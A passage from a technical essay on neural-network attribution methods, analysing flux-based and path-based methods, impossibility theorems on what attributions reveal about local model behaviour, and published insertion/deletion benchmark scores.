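where $\eta$ is the error of the linear approximation. The contributions of one point add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$ minus this error. They would account for the whole output only if $f(\tilde x)$ and $\eta$ were both zero.

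Conveniently, the user does not have to choose a baseline image. But with 20 points, the algorithm uses at most 20 baselines, each selected using the model's gradient. It does not accumulate gradients over every baseline and path. Nor does it use the divergence theorem, which relates a volume to its entire closed surface and so does not apply to the part with negative flux alone.

### Searching for a minimum on the sphere

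The search rests on a lemma about the version without the sign operation. Start anywhere on the sphere and repeat

$$x^{(k)} = x - \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla f(x^{(k-1)})}{|\nabla f(x^{(k-1)})|}$$

According to the lemma, $f(x^{(k)})$ converges to a local minimum of $f$ on the sphere if the gradient is continuous. For a confident prediction, the output at that minimum would most likely be lower than at the centre.

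The lemma is false as stated. The function $f = \tfrac12 x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$, used earlier, is a counterexample with centre (0, 0) and $\varepsilon = 1$. The minimum on the circle is 0.5, at (±1, 0), and the maximum is 2, at (0, ±1). From (0.8, 0.6) the recurrence goes to (−0.32, −0.95) and then to (0.08, 1.00). The output rises from 1.04 to 1.85 to 1.99 and converges to the maximum.

The reason is clearest for a general quadratic function centred at 0,

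$$f(x) = \tfrac12\, x^{\mathsf T} H x$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient is $Hx$, so each step multiplies the current point by $-H$ and rescales it to length $\varepsilon$. This is power iteration, a standard way of finding the direction in which a matrix stretches vectors the most. From almost any starting point, it converges to the direction of greatest absolute curvature if one direction has more than all the others, possibly switching between opposite points on the way. If $H$ is positive definite, meaning that the function curves upwards in every direction, that direction gives the maximum on the sphere. If $H$ is negative definite, so that the function curves downwards everywhere, it gives the minimum, and the lemma holds.

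The search fails at the bottom of a bowl because there is no negative flux there, though one might object that a confident prediction does not sit at such a point. The search can also fail when negative flux exists. The function $f = -\tfrac12 x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has negative flux around (±1, 0), but the recurrence moves to (0, ±1), where the flux is positive, because the upward curvature is larger.

A steep enough slope at the centre prevents this. For a quadratic function, the recurrence always reaches the minimum on the sphere if the gradient at the centre is longer than twice the radius times the largest absolute curvature. Under this condition, every gradient on the sphere points within 30 degrees of the one at the centre. The lemma then holds, but the search is also least necessary, because a single step against the gradient at the input would already reach a point with negative flux.

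The error in the proof is a circular step. Li and colleagues start from an update that moves along the sphere, using only the part of the gradient tangent to it. To simplify this update, they replace the inward normal with the normal component of the normalised gradient. The two are equal only if the gradient already points straight inwards, which is the condition a minimum with negative flux would satisfy. A sounder way to find a minimum would be to take small steps along the tangent and return to the sphere after each one.

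The algorithm also does not check the sign of the flux before adding a point. In the bowl-shaped example, the signed step from (0.8, 0.6) leads to (−1, −1), where the output is 2.5, compared with 0 at the centre. This point contributes −1 and −4 to the attributions. The formula would give both features zero because no point on the circle has negative flux.

Li and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism. They present the surface integral as a general formulation and the algorithm as only "one way of approximation", and they expect that others could be more accurate. This is a fair reply to the problems with the resampling, the signed step and the lemma, which a better search could fix. It does not help with the linear test, because the formula itself gives (−3.6, −6.4) and a more accurate approximation would only come closer to that result.

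### Flux in a ReLU network

The usual form of the divergence theorem requires the gradient to change smoothly. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps at the borders between linear pieces. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it safe to assume that the gradient is smooth within a small enough neighbourhood.

For the network's raw scores, this assumption makes the neighbourhood uninformative. If the ball fits inside one linear piece, the gradient is constant throughout it and the total flux is zero. The negative flux then depends only on the gradient at the input, and its formula again gives the squared weights, so the signs of the weights are lost.

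If the ball does cross a border, the divergence is concentrated there. Because the output is continuous, the gradient can jump only in the direction perpendicular to the border. Let $\nu$ be the unit vector in that direction, $c$ the size of the jump in slope along $\nu$, positive if the slope increases, and $A$ the area of the border inside the ball. Feature $i$'s share of the total flux is then

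$$c\,A\,\nu_i^2$$

and the total flux is the sum of these terms over all the borders in the ball. For the saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the flux is the slope at the right end of the interval minus the slope at the left end. It is 0 for any radius below 1 and −1 for any radius above 1, so it registers the kink as soon as the interval includes it.

In more than one dimension, the squared entries of $\nu$ don't show whether each feature raises or lowers the output. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - 4x_2)$ and a unit circle centred on its border, the jump is 5, the border inside the circle has length 2, and $\nu$ is (0.6, −0.8), so the shares are 3.6 for $x_1$ and 6.4 for $x_2$. Both are positive because the slope increases across the border, although raising $x_2$ lowers the output wherever it has any effect.

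Probabilities also have curvature inside a linear piece, because the softmax step bends them. With two classes and a score difference of $w \cdot x + b$, the second derivative of the predicted class's probability $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x_i^2} = p(1-p)(1-2p)\,w_i^2$$

For any prediction with $p$ above ½, this is negative for every feature with a non-zero weight, whether the feature supports the predicted class or counts against it.

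## Whether attributions can reveal local behaviour

Flux shares do not show the direction in which a feature acts. Path attributions have signs, and people often take a positive one to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero to mean that the feature does not matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result. They proved that for a large family of methods, including Integrated Gradients, such conclusions can be no more reliable than guessing, even for very small changes to a feature.

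A function of one feature is enough to show the problem:

$$f(x) = 0.75x^2 - x$$

Suppose the model is $f(x) = 0.75x^2 - x$, the input is $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0. The output is 0 at the baseline and −0.25 at the input, so every complete method gives $x$ an attribution of −0.25. The slope, $1.5x - 1$, is negative below $x = 2/3$ and positive above it, and at the input it is +0.5. Someone who wants to raise the output, and lowers $x$ slightly because its attribution is negative, will therefore reduce the output instead. At $x = 0.9$ the output falls to −0.29, while at $x = 1.1$ it rises to −0.19. Lowering $x$ brings the output above −0.25 only once $x$ is below 1/3.

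### Guessing, sensitivity and specificity

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the local question as a statistical test. Suppose that a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as feature $j$ increases within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value $x_j$, with the other features fixed. The user sees only the attributions and follows some rule, which may involve chance. Let $h$ be the probability that the rule gives the answer "falls". The rule's quality is its success rate on the least favourable model of each kind:

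$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \text{ rises}} (1 - h), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \text{ falls}} h$$

where inf is the lowest value over all models in the class. A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. One who always answers "falls" has 0 and 1. Pure guessing always gives a sum of 1, so a rule is useful only if its sum is higher.

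The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and *linearity*. Linearity here concerns only additive models, which have the form $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. In such a model, feature $j$ must get the attribution that it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. This is a weaker condition than the axiom of linearity over models combined with dummy. Together with completeness, it fixes the attribution in every additive model:

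$$a_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big]$$

where $X_j$ is the baseline's value of feature $j$. The attribution depends on the output at the input and the average output at the baselines, and on nothing in between.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline distribution has some weight further than $\delta$ from the input in feature $j$. With a single baseline, this means the feature differs from its baseline value by more than $\delta$. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour under test within $\delta$ of $x_j$ with straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can do this when the behaviour is itself piecewise linear, but linear models cannot.

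Under these conditions, for every complete and linear method and every rule,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The same bound holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as "the output changes" and "the output stays the same".

### Changing the model away from the input

The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input and changes it elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value. Take the input 1, the baseline 0 and $\delta = 0.2$. Let $f(t) = t$ between 0.8 and 1.2, so that the output rises near the input, and continue the function to the left of 0.8 as a straight line with slope $\beta$. The output at the baseline is then $0.8 - 0.8\beta$, and the attribution is

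$$a = 1 - (0.8 - 0.8\beta) = 0.2 + 0.8\beta$$

With $\beta = -0.25$ the attribution is 0, and with $\beta = 6$ it is 5. The same construction works for any other behaviour near the input:

| Behaviour between 0.8 and 1.2 | Slope between 0 and 0.8 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with slope 1 | −0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Falls with slope −1 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
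| Rises with slope 1 | −1.5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Constant | 1.25 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The top two rows are enough to prove the theorem. The attribution is 0 in both, so any rule outputs "falls" with the same probability $q$ for both models. Its specificity is therefore at most $1 - q$ and its sensitivity at most $q$. The attributions of the other features do not help, because both models ignore those features and so their attributions are also zero.

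The slopes in these examples are moderate. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the proof still works if the class contains only models whose slopes stay below some limit.

The theorem shows that a user needs to know more about the model before trusting its attributions. It does not show that attributions usually mislead, because specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied an average case, using models of the form $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At the input 1 with baseline 0, the attribution is $a - 1$ and the slope is $na - 1$, so their signs differ when $a$ lies between $1/n$ and 1. This happens in 15% of models for $n = 2$, and the share approaches 34% as $n$ grows.

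They also state a stronger result, that the signs should differ in more than a quarter of models when the average of $X^n$ over the baseline distribution lies between ½ and 1. But their proof also assumes that the average baseline is 0, which they leave out of the statement. For $n = 2$, a single baseline of 0.8 meets the stated condition, yet the signs differ in only 2% of models, because the baseline is close to the input and the average slope between them is therefore close to the slope at the input.

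### Which methods the theorem covers

The theorem covers Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and every fixed weighted average over baselines and monotone paths, so averaging over more paths or baselines is not enough to avoid it. In an additive model, attributions do not depend on the path, so adding paths does not change them. Adding baselines changes only the average $\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$, and changing the model outside the neighbourhood can still give that average any value.

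Some methods whose paths depend on the model are also covered. Guided Integrated Gradients fails linearity over models, but it satisfies the weaker linearity condition because its baseline is fixed and, in an additive model, every path between fixed endpoints gives the same attributions. Exact geodesic paths and spectral paths satisfy it for the same reason.

If every baseline lay within $\delta$ of the input in feature $j$, the attribution in an additive model would compare outputs inside the neighbourhood, and the proof would no longer work. Local Path Integration doesn't meet this condition, because the baselines that Yang and colleagues use are other photographs with similar class scores, and many of their pixels differ more than slightly from those of the input. The choice of baselines depends partly on the model, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the method, but this doesn't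 guarantee that its attributions reveal local behaviour.

The theorem also does not cover Adversarial Gradient Integration, because its baselines change with the model, or flux, because flux shares do not satisfy completeness. But a symmetry argument shows that neither can reveal the direction in which a feature acts. Reflecting the model in feature $j$ about the input gives a new model whose output at $x_j + t$ is the old model's output at $x_j - t$, so the slope at the input changes sign. An attack on the new model follows the mirror image of the original path, as long as it stays clear of the limits on pixel values. Both the slope and the step in feature $j$ change sign at every point on the path, so their product, and therefore the attribution, stays the same. On a sphere around the input, the slope and the normal's entry for feature $j$ also both change sign, so the flux share stays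 the same too.

A model and its mirror image get identical attributions from Adversarial Gradient Integration and from Negative Flux Aggregation at every input, even if the model is linear. No rule based on these attributions can therefore determine whether a feature should rise or fall. Negative flux can still help show whether a feature matters, because on a small sphere where the model is nearly linear, a feature's share is proportional to its squared slope, which is zero only if the slope is zero.

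SmoothGrad doesn't satisfy completeness, and reflecting the model does reverse the sign of its attribution. But it has no general guarantee either. Consider a function with slope 1 within 0.2 of the input 1 and slope −0.25 everywhere else. Its average slope over the interval from 0 to 2 is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-0.25) = 0$$

and the average slope of its mirror image is also 0. Averaging over a radius of 0.2 would give 1 and −1. A neighbourhood average can therefore fail if its radius is larger than the change that the user cares about. With many features there is another mismatch, because SmoothGrad perturbs all the features at once, whereas the question is about changing one and keeping the others fixed.

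### What remains unproved for Reveal-IG

Reveal-IG falls outside the theorem for a technical reason. As Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge, its attributions add up to a change in the average output, whereas the theorem's definition of completeness uses the output at the input itself.

The proof also works with a fixed noise level. In an additive model, feature $j$ gets the average of $f_j$ over the final distribution minus its average over the starting one. We can leave $f_j$ unchanged within $\delta$ of $x_j$ and add a linear ramp that begins far away. Samples from the broad starting distribution land on the ramp more often than samples from the narrow final one, so the ramp changes the two averages by different amounts. We can therefore give the attribution any value by choosing the ramp's slope, without changing the model near the input.

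Murphy and Shrestha's experiments show that distant structure affects Reveal-IG less than it affects Integrated Gradients. But nobody has proved a positive result, such as that Reveal-IG's attributions identify the direction of local change whenever the model is smooth enough compared with the final noise level.

### When the gradient succeeds

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, which uses no baseline, succeeds at one local task. The task is to distinguish models whose output changes by at most $\varepsilon\delta/2$ when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from models whose output changes by more than $\varepsilon\delta$. Close to the input, the change in output is nearly the slope times the distance. If the error of this approximation stays below $\varepsilon\delta/4$, a slope of more than $\tfrac34\varepsilon$ in absolute value perfectly identifies the models with the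 larger change. Complete and linear methods fail at the same task for every small enough $\delta$.

In the proof, however, $\delta$ depends on the model, so the proof does not give one radius that works for a whole rich class. For any fixed radius $\delta$, a function that is flat for a distance of $\delta/2$ from the input and then rises steeply has a gradient of zero at the input. A constant function does too, so the gradient cannot be used to distinguish them.

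A common radius exists if slopes cannot change too quickly. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the approximation error is at most $\beta\delta^2/2$, so the radius

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

works for every model in the class. This restriction does not rescue Integrated Gradients. If the baseline is more than about six times $\delta$ away, the slope has room to turn gradually and cancel the change near the input. ReLU networks do not satisfy the restriction at all, because their slopes jump, although within one linear piece the gradient predicts every change exactly.

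The most reliable way to learn how a model responds to a change is to make the change and run the model. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per unit of change in a feature, and differs from its original value by 0.01 somewhere within a distance of 0.05. It must then differ over at least a fifth of that interval, so ten random values detect the change with a probability of at least 89%. For changes to ten features together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs detect a comparable effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Testing each of 150,528 pixel values separately would avoid that growth but still take about 1.5 million runs, whereas one backward pass gives the slope for every pixel.

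### Recourse and spurious features in trained networks

Trained networks might be much better behaved than the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including credit applications and wine measurements, and three datasets of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 test examples. On images, they used only ten sampled pixels.

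To find the true local behaviour, they made 20 copies of each example with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then used the attributions for two tasks:

- *Recourse*: does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it? A loan applicant might ask this about income.
- *Spurious features*: does the output vary strongly when the feature changes? A doctor might ask this about a watermark on an X-ray. The threshold was the 80th percentile of the variation that they measured on other examples.

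They compared Integrated Gradients and SHAP with three local methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. SHAP averages Shapley values over baselines from the data, and LIME fits a linear model to the outputs on perturbed inputs. For each method they plotted sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at 40 thresholds. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance on almost every task. The local methods did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, but not all. On the image datasets, every method was close to chance.

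Part of the failure on the recourse task comes from how the test uses the attributions, which is to predict that raising a feature helps if its attribution exceeds a threshold. In a linear model, the Integrated Gradients attribution is $w_j(x_j - x_j')$. If the baseline is the feature's average, the difference is negative for every example below the average, so the attribution has the opposite sign to the weight. The test would therefore do badly even on a linear model, although dividing the attribution by $x_j - x_j'$ recovers the weight exactly. SHAP has the same problem. With the feature's minimum as the baseline, the difference is never negative, which may explain why Bilodeau and colleagues found that the minimum generally worked better than a baseline of zeros, which was the average after rescaling.

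Dividing by the distance would be a fairer test, but the result can still have the wrong sign. For $0.75x^2 - x$, the distance is 1, so the result is still −0.25.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the local methods did better on tables because networks for tabular data can be quite simple. Another possible reason is that a single pixel rarely affects an image classifier much. The recourse task counts any difference in average output, however small, so the correct answer for many pixels may depend on tiny effects. When Bilodeau and colleagues tried smaller shifts, the output sometimes did not change within numerical precision. The result on images is therefore strong evidence against using these attributions for single pixels, but weaker evidence about larger regions, such as a whole watermark.

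### No explanation suits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem concerns a different limitation, which also applies to the gradient and SmoothGrad. In their framework, an explanation is a simple model $g$, usually linear, that approximates the network $f$ in some neighbourhood. Let $\ell(f, g, x)$ be the loss at the input $x$, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of simple models. The distance from the network to this set is the lowest worst-case loss that any simple model can achieve:

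$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \max_x\; \ell(f, g, x)$$

The theorem states that an explanation $g^*$, however well it fits in one neighbourhood of an input, has a largest loss of at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ in some other neighbourhood of that input.

To prove this, let the new neighbourhood be the straight segment from the explained input to the input where $g^*$ has its largest loss. Since $g^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, that loss is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. The segment contains that input, so the largest loss on the segment is also at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

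If loss is measured by absolute error, the best straight-line approximation to $f(x) = 0.75x^2 - x$ on the interval from 0 to 2 is never off by more than 0.375. The tangent at $x = 1$, which is the explanation the gradient gives, is nearly perfect close to 1 but off by 0.75 at both ends. If the network is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem is vacuous.

The theorem shows that calling one explanation the best makes no sense until someone has chosen a neighbourhood. It does not show that explanations fail near the input, because the neighbourhood in the proof can extend far from the input, and the explanation may fit badly only at its far end. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is stronger in this respect, because it concerns the neighbourhood that the user asks about.

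Han and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a network that predicts life expectancy. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. When they replaced those features with zero, Integrated Gradients and other methods that compare the input with a zero baseline did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Which method does best therefore depends partly on how the test perturbs the input.

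### Which functions make explanations informative

If attributions are unreliable for arbitrary models, they might still be trustworthy for some kinds of models. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) examines this possibility with a tool from learning theory. Suppose someone knows that the model $f$ belongs to a class of functions and sees its output at $x_0$. The candidates for $f$ are then all the functions in the class with the same output at $x_0$. An explanation narrows these to the functions that would have received the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation *informative* if the remaining set is less complex than the set before it.

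They measure complexity by how well a set of functions $\mathcal{F}$ can fit random labels. Draw $n$ random inputs $x_i$ and give each a random label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity is

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1\, g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n\, g(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

where sup is the highest value over all functions in the set.

For linear functions, the output and gradient at one point determine the whole function. The set of linear functions that match both therefore has complexity 0, and the gradient is as informative as it can be.

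The gradient is not informative for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. A function that fits the random labels perfectly can be altered in a tiny region around $x_0$ so that its gradient there matches that of $f$. If the region is small enough, the random inputs almost certainly lie outside it, so the fit is still perfect and the complexity is 1 both before and after the explanation. The same holds for all polynomials, and for functions that stay close to a straight line but may have tiny, steep wiggles.

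The gradient becomes informative if both its length and its rate of change are bounded, but bounding its length alone is not enough. The rate of change is the same quantity $\beta$ that gives the gradient a common radius in Bilodeau and colleagues' task, so both lines of work lead to the same condition. Alternatively, the developer can add to the explanation a guarantee that the gradient changes slowly within a stated radius of $x_0$. The gradient is then informative for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients.

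Günther and colleagues found a similar pattern for SHAP, even though SHAP uses outputs from a large part of the input space. SHAP values depend on the average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A decision tree of unlimited depth can fit random labels with leaves so small that they contain none of these inputs. SHAP is therefore not informative for such trees, but it is informative for trees of limited depth if $n$ is large enough.

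They have no theorem for Integrated Gradients, and they suggest that it might behave differently because its paths cover larger regions. But if any differentiable function is allowed and there are at least two features, the earlier observation about thin tubes shows that a function can fit the random labels and still have the same Integrated Gradients attributions as $f$. We can construct one from a function that fits the random labels and has the right output at $x_0$, by blending it smoothly into $f$ inside a very thin tube around the line. The random inputs almost certainly miss the tube, so the fit is still perfect. The gradients on the line are now those of $f$, so the attributions match. The same argument works for any finite number of paths.

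Subtracting the sum of the Integrated Gradients attributions from $f(x_0)$ gives the output at the baseline. If the model's slopes are bounded, this also restricts the possible outputs near the baseline, but the local question is about behaviour near $x_0$.

One limit of the definition is that an explanation counts as informative if it reduces complexity by any amount, anywhere in the input space. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet measure how much information an explanation provides, or how small $\beta$ must be for gradients to be useful in practice, so their negative results are easier to apply than their positive ones.

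### The path methods' reply

A defender of path methods can accept all these theorems and reply that the methods are meant to divide up the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at a baseline, not to describe local behaviour. For $0.75x^2 - x$, the attribution of −0.25 is exactly that difference. In the impossibility proof, the rising and falling models each have the same output at the baseline and at the input, so an attribution of 0 correctly gives the difference for both.

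Murphy and Shrestha describe completeness as both the strength and the burden of path methods, because a complete method has to include everything that happens along the path. If it ignored behaviour far from the input, its attributions would no longer explain the total change in the model's output.

Günther and colleagues consider a related objection, that an explanation only has to give reasons for one decision and need not reveal anything else about the function. They reply that all methods in practical use probe the model at other inputs, so their results necessarily limit, to some extent, how it could behave there. This is a good reason to study what an attribution reveals, but it does not make local behaviour the right thing to ask about for every method.

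The reply from path methods is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't cover the way people use attributions when they want to change something. Consider two yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and 0, and the output

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

which is 1 when exactly one of the features is present and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature an attribution of 0. The total change is indeed 0, and the features play equal roles. Yet removing either feature on its own raises the output from 0 to 1. Anyone who treated the zeros as evidence that the features could be dropped without effect, as in the cancer trial study, would be wrong about both.

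A path method can measure the effect of a specific change to the input if the baseline is the changed input. For a decrease of $\delta$ in feature $j$, the baseline is the input with only that feature lowered by $\delta$. On every monotone path, feature $j$ then receives the entire difference between the two outputs, and the other features receive zero. This attribution is correct for any model, but the same difference can be calculated by running the model twice, without gradients.

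## What the experimental comparisons show

Most published comparisons of attribution methods remove or restore pixels in the order of their attributions, run the model again, and record how fast its confidence falls or rises. The scores differ widely between methods, but they also depend on what replaces the removed pixels and on whether the ranking uses the signs of the attributions.

### Insertion and deletion scores

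An insertion test usually starts from a black or heavily blurred image and adds the photograph's pixels, from highest attribution to lowest. A deletion test starts from the full photograph and removes pixels in the same order. Each test's score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence as pixels are added or removed. A good attribution map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

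The same ranking can do well on the insertion test and badly on the deletion test, or the reverse. For example, a map might rank the pixels of a four-pixel picture, each present (1) or absent (0), in the order 1, 3, 4, 2. If pixel 1 or pixel 2 alone is enough for the class, then $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$. Insertion adds pixel 1 first and the output is 1 from then on, the best possible score. Deletion also removes pixel 1 first, but pixel 2 keeps the output at 1 until the last step, the worst possible score. If the class requires both pixels, so $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the same ranking gets the best deletion score and the worst insertion score.

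Both scores depend only on how the attributions rank the pixels, so they do not test whether the attributions have the right sizes or add up to the right total.

A more serious fault is that partly blanked pictures are unlike the training data. Removing scattered pixels leaves sharp edges all over the image, and the network may fail to recognise the object for that reason alone. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, restored pixels in the order each map ranked them and compared the activations in VGG16's last feature block with those for the full photograph. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.64 for Grad-CAM++, whose maps mark broad regions, and 0.26 for Integrated Gradients.

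A map of scattered pixels can therefore get low scores in both tests, whichever pixels it selects. Li and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to reduce this problem. The subtraction cancels the effect of the unnatural edges only if they lower both curves by the same amount, which isn't guaranteed.

### Adversarial Gradient Integration and the plain gradient

Pan and colleagues tested Adversarial Gradient Integration on 1,000 ImageNet images, with different numbers of false classes:

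| Method | Deletion, InceptionV3 | Insertion, InceptionV3 | Deletion, ResNet152 | Insertion, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.032 | 0.294 | 0.030 | 0.262 |
| Plain gradient | 0.036 | 0.537 | 0.056 | 0.407 |
| Adversarial, 1 class | 0.043 | 0.408 | 0.044 | 0.405 |
| Adversarial, 5 classes | 0.043 | 0.503 | 0.052 | 0.475 |
| Adversarial, 10 classes | 0.046 | 0.532 | 0.056 | 0.489 |
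| Adversarial, 20 classes | 0.048 | 0.561 | 0.060 | 0.503 |

Integrated Gradients has the best deletion score on both networks, and the adversarial method with 20 classes has the best insertion score. Pan and colleagues give more weight to insertion because all the deletion scores are small, and very small deletion scores carry little information when networks are so vulnerable to adversarial changes. They conclude that their adversarial method is better at finding the object.

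The adversarial method beats Integrated Gradients by a large margin, but its lead over the plain gradient is smaller. On InceptionV3, the plain gradient reaches an insertion score of 0.537 with a single backward pass, and the adversarial method needs more than ten classes to beat it. With 20 classes, the adversarial method's insertion score minus its deletion score is 0.513, only slightly above the plain gradient's 0.501. The lead is clearer on ResNet152, at 0.443 to 0.351.

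The table does not show which part of the method helps. Using more classes raises the insertion score but worsens the deletion score. The table has no scores for a straight path between the same endpoints, so readers cannot separate the effect of the curve from that of the adversarial baselines.

Pan and colleagues also ran two sanity checks, randomising the network's parameters in one and the labels in the other. In their example, the heatmap changed substantially in both, as it should. Guided backpropagation, which passes back only non-negative gradients, failed the label check. Such checks can identify a map that does not depend on the network, but they do not show which of the maps that pass is best.

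### Negative flux with one point and with twenty

For Negative Flux Aggregation, Li and colleagues used 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, five from each class. They ran each test twice, once replacing pixels with black and once with a blurred copy of the image, and averaged the results:

| Method | Deletion, VGG19 | Insertion, VGG19 | Deletion, ResNet152 | Insertion, ResNet152 | Deletion, InceptionV3 | Insertion, InceptionV3 |
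|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.071 | 0.223 | 0.132 | 0.332 | 0.122 | 0.375 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.065 | 0.312 | 0.091 | 0.380 | 0.079 | 0.465 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.054 | 0.304 | 0.090 | 0.437 | 0.096 | 0.465 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.041 | 0.338 | 0.066 | 0.447 | 0.049 | 0.478 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.040 | 0.401 | 0.068 | 0.480 | 0.059 | 0.480 |
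| Negative flux, 1 point | 0.034 | 0.416 | 0.055 | 0.485 | 0.048 | 0.544 |
| Negative flux, 10 points | 0.052 | 0.521 | 0.076 | 0.568 | 0.066 | 0.618 |
| Negative flux, 20 points | 0.059 | 0.535 | 0.081 | 0.578 | 0.068 | 0.625 |

With one point, the method has the best deletion score on every network and beats all five competitors on insertion. Going from 1 point to 20 on VGG19 raises insertion from 0.416 to 0.535 but worsens deletion from 0.034 to 0.059. With 20 points, deletion is worse than for Expected Gradients and Adversarial Gradient Integration on all three networks. Insertion minus deletion still improves, from 0.382 to 0.476 on VGG19.

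The result for one point depends on the radius. The table uses a radius of 0.1, but Li and colleagues also tried 0.05 and 0.2:

| Deletion score with 1 point | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.046 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| ResNet152 | 0.080 | 0.055 | 0.078 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.065 |

At either of the other radii, Expected Gradients and Adversarial Gradient Integration have better deletion scores on all three networks than the method using one point. Using one point therefore beats every competitor on both insertion and deletion only at the radius used in the main table. Insertion minus deletion is less sensitive to the radius. It stays above every competitor's at all three radii, and for a given network and number of points it varies by at most 0.028.

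The algorithm ranks pixels well by this measure, but these scores do not show that flux is the reason. In a linear model, the published algorithm returns the absolute gradient, and with many points it averages something similar over nearby images. The natural control is therefore to average absolute gradients at random nearby points. The table omits both this control and the plain gradient, which came close to Adversarial Gradient Integration on InceptionV3 in the 2021 study.

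### Scores from different studies

Scores from the two studies are not directly comparable, although the studies share two networks and two methods. On InceptionV3, Integrated Gradients has a deletion score of 0.032 in the 2021 study and 0.122 in the 2023 study. The adversarial method's insertion score is 0.561 in 2021 and 0.480 in 2023. The order of the two methods on deletion also changes, with Integrated Gradients better in 2021 and the adversarial method better in 2023.

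The studies used different images and replacements for removed pixels. A blurred image keeps colours and rough shapes, which can help the network recognise the object after the test has removed many pixels. Zhang and McMillan add that scores change with the choice of target class, the preprocessing and the number of points on the curve, so they recomputed every map under one protocol. In their test of one method on 500 images, switching the replacement from black to blur, both for making the maps and for scoring them, raised the insertion score from 0.487 to 0.628. This increase is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring methods in the tables above.

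Comparisons within another group's study are more useful. Yang and colleagues, whose results on 50,000 images appear earlier, found that Adversarial Gradient Integration beat Integrated Gradients on both scores for VGG-16 and ResNet-34. This independently supports the claim about insertion. But the plain gradient again performed well. On ResNet-34, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.312, higher than the 0.253 for Adversarial Gradient Integration.

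Zhang and McMillan independently found the same odd pattern for Integrated Gradients. On 3,000 ImageNet images, it had the lowest deletion score and the lowest insertion score of all the methods they tested, on both VGG16 and ResNet50. They did not test Adversarial Gradient Integration or Negative Flux Aggregation, and all the flux scores above come from the group that developed the method.

### High insertion scores through other channels

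Zhang and McMillan then asked whether a high insertion score shows that a map has found the evidence behind the original prediction. They built a method that optimises the insertion curve directly. It learns five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image, maximising the class score at each level, then averages the masks to rank the pixels.

To see how the network arrives at these scores, they looked for the internal channels that support the prediction on the full photograph. They switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with the same channels switched off and calculated

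$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}$$

A value near 1 means that the pixels bring back the prediction by a different internal route, which Zhang and McMillan call *pathway rerouting*. The results for VGG16 on ImageNet were:

| Ranking | Insertion | Deletion | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.357 |
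| Plain gradient | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.339 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.075 | 0.347 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 |
| Direct optimisation, with filter | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 |
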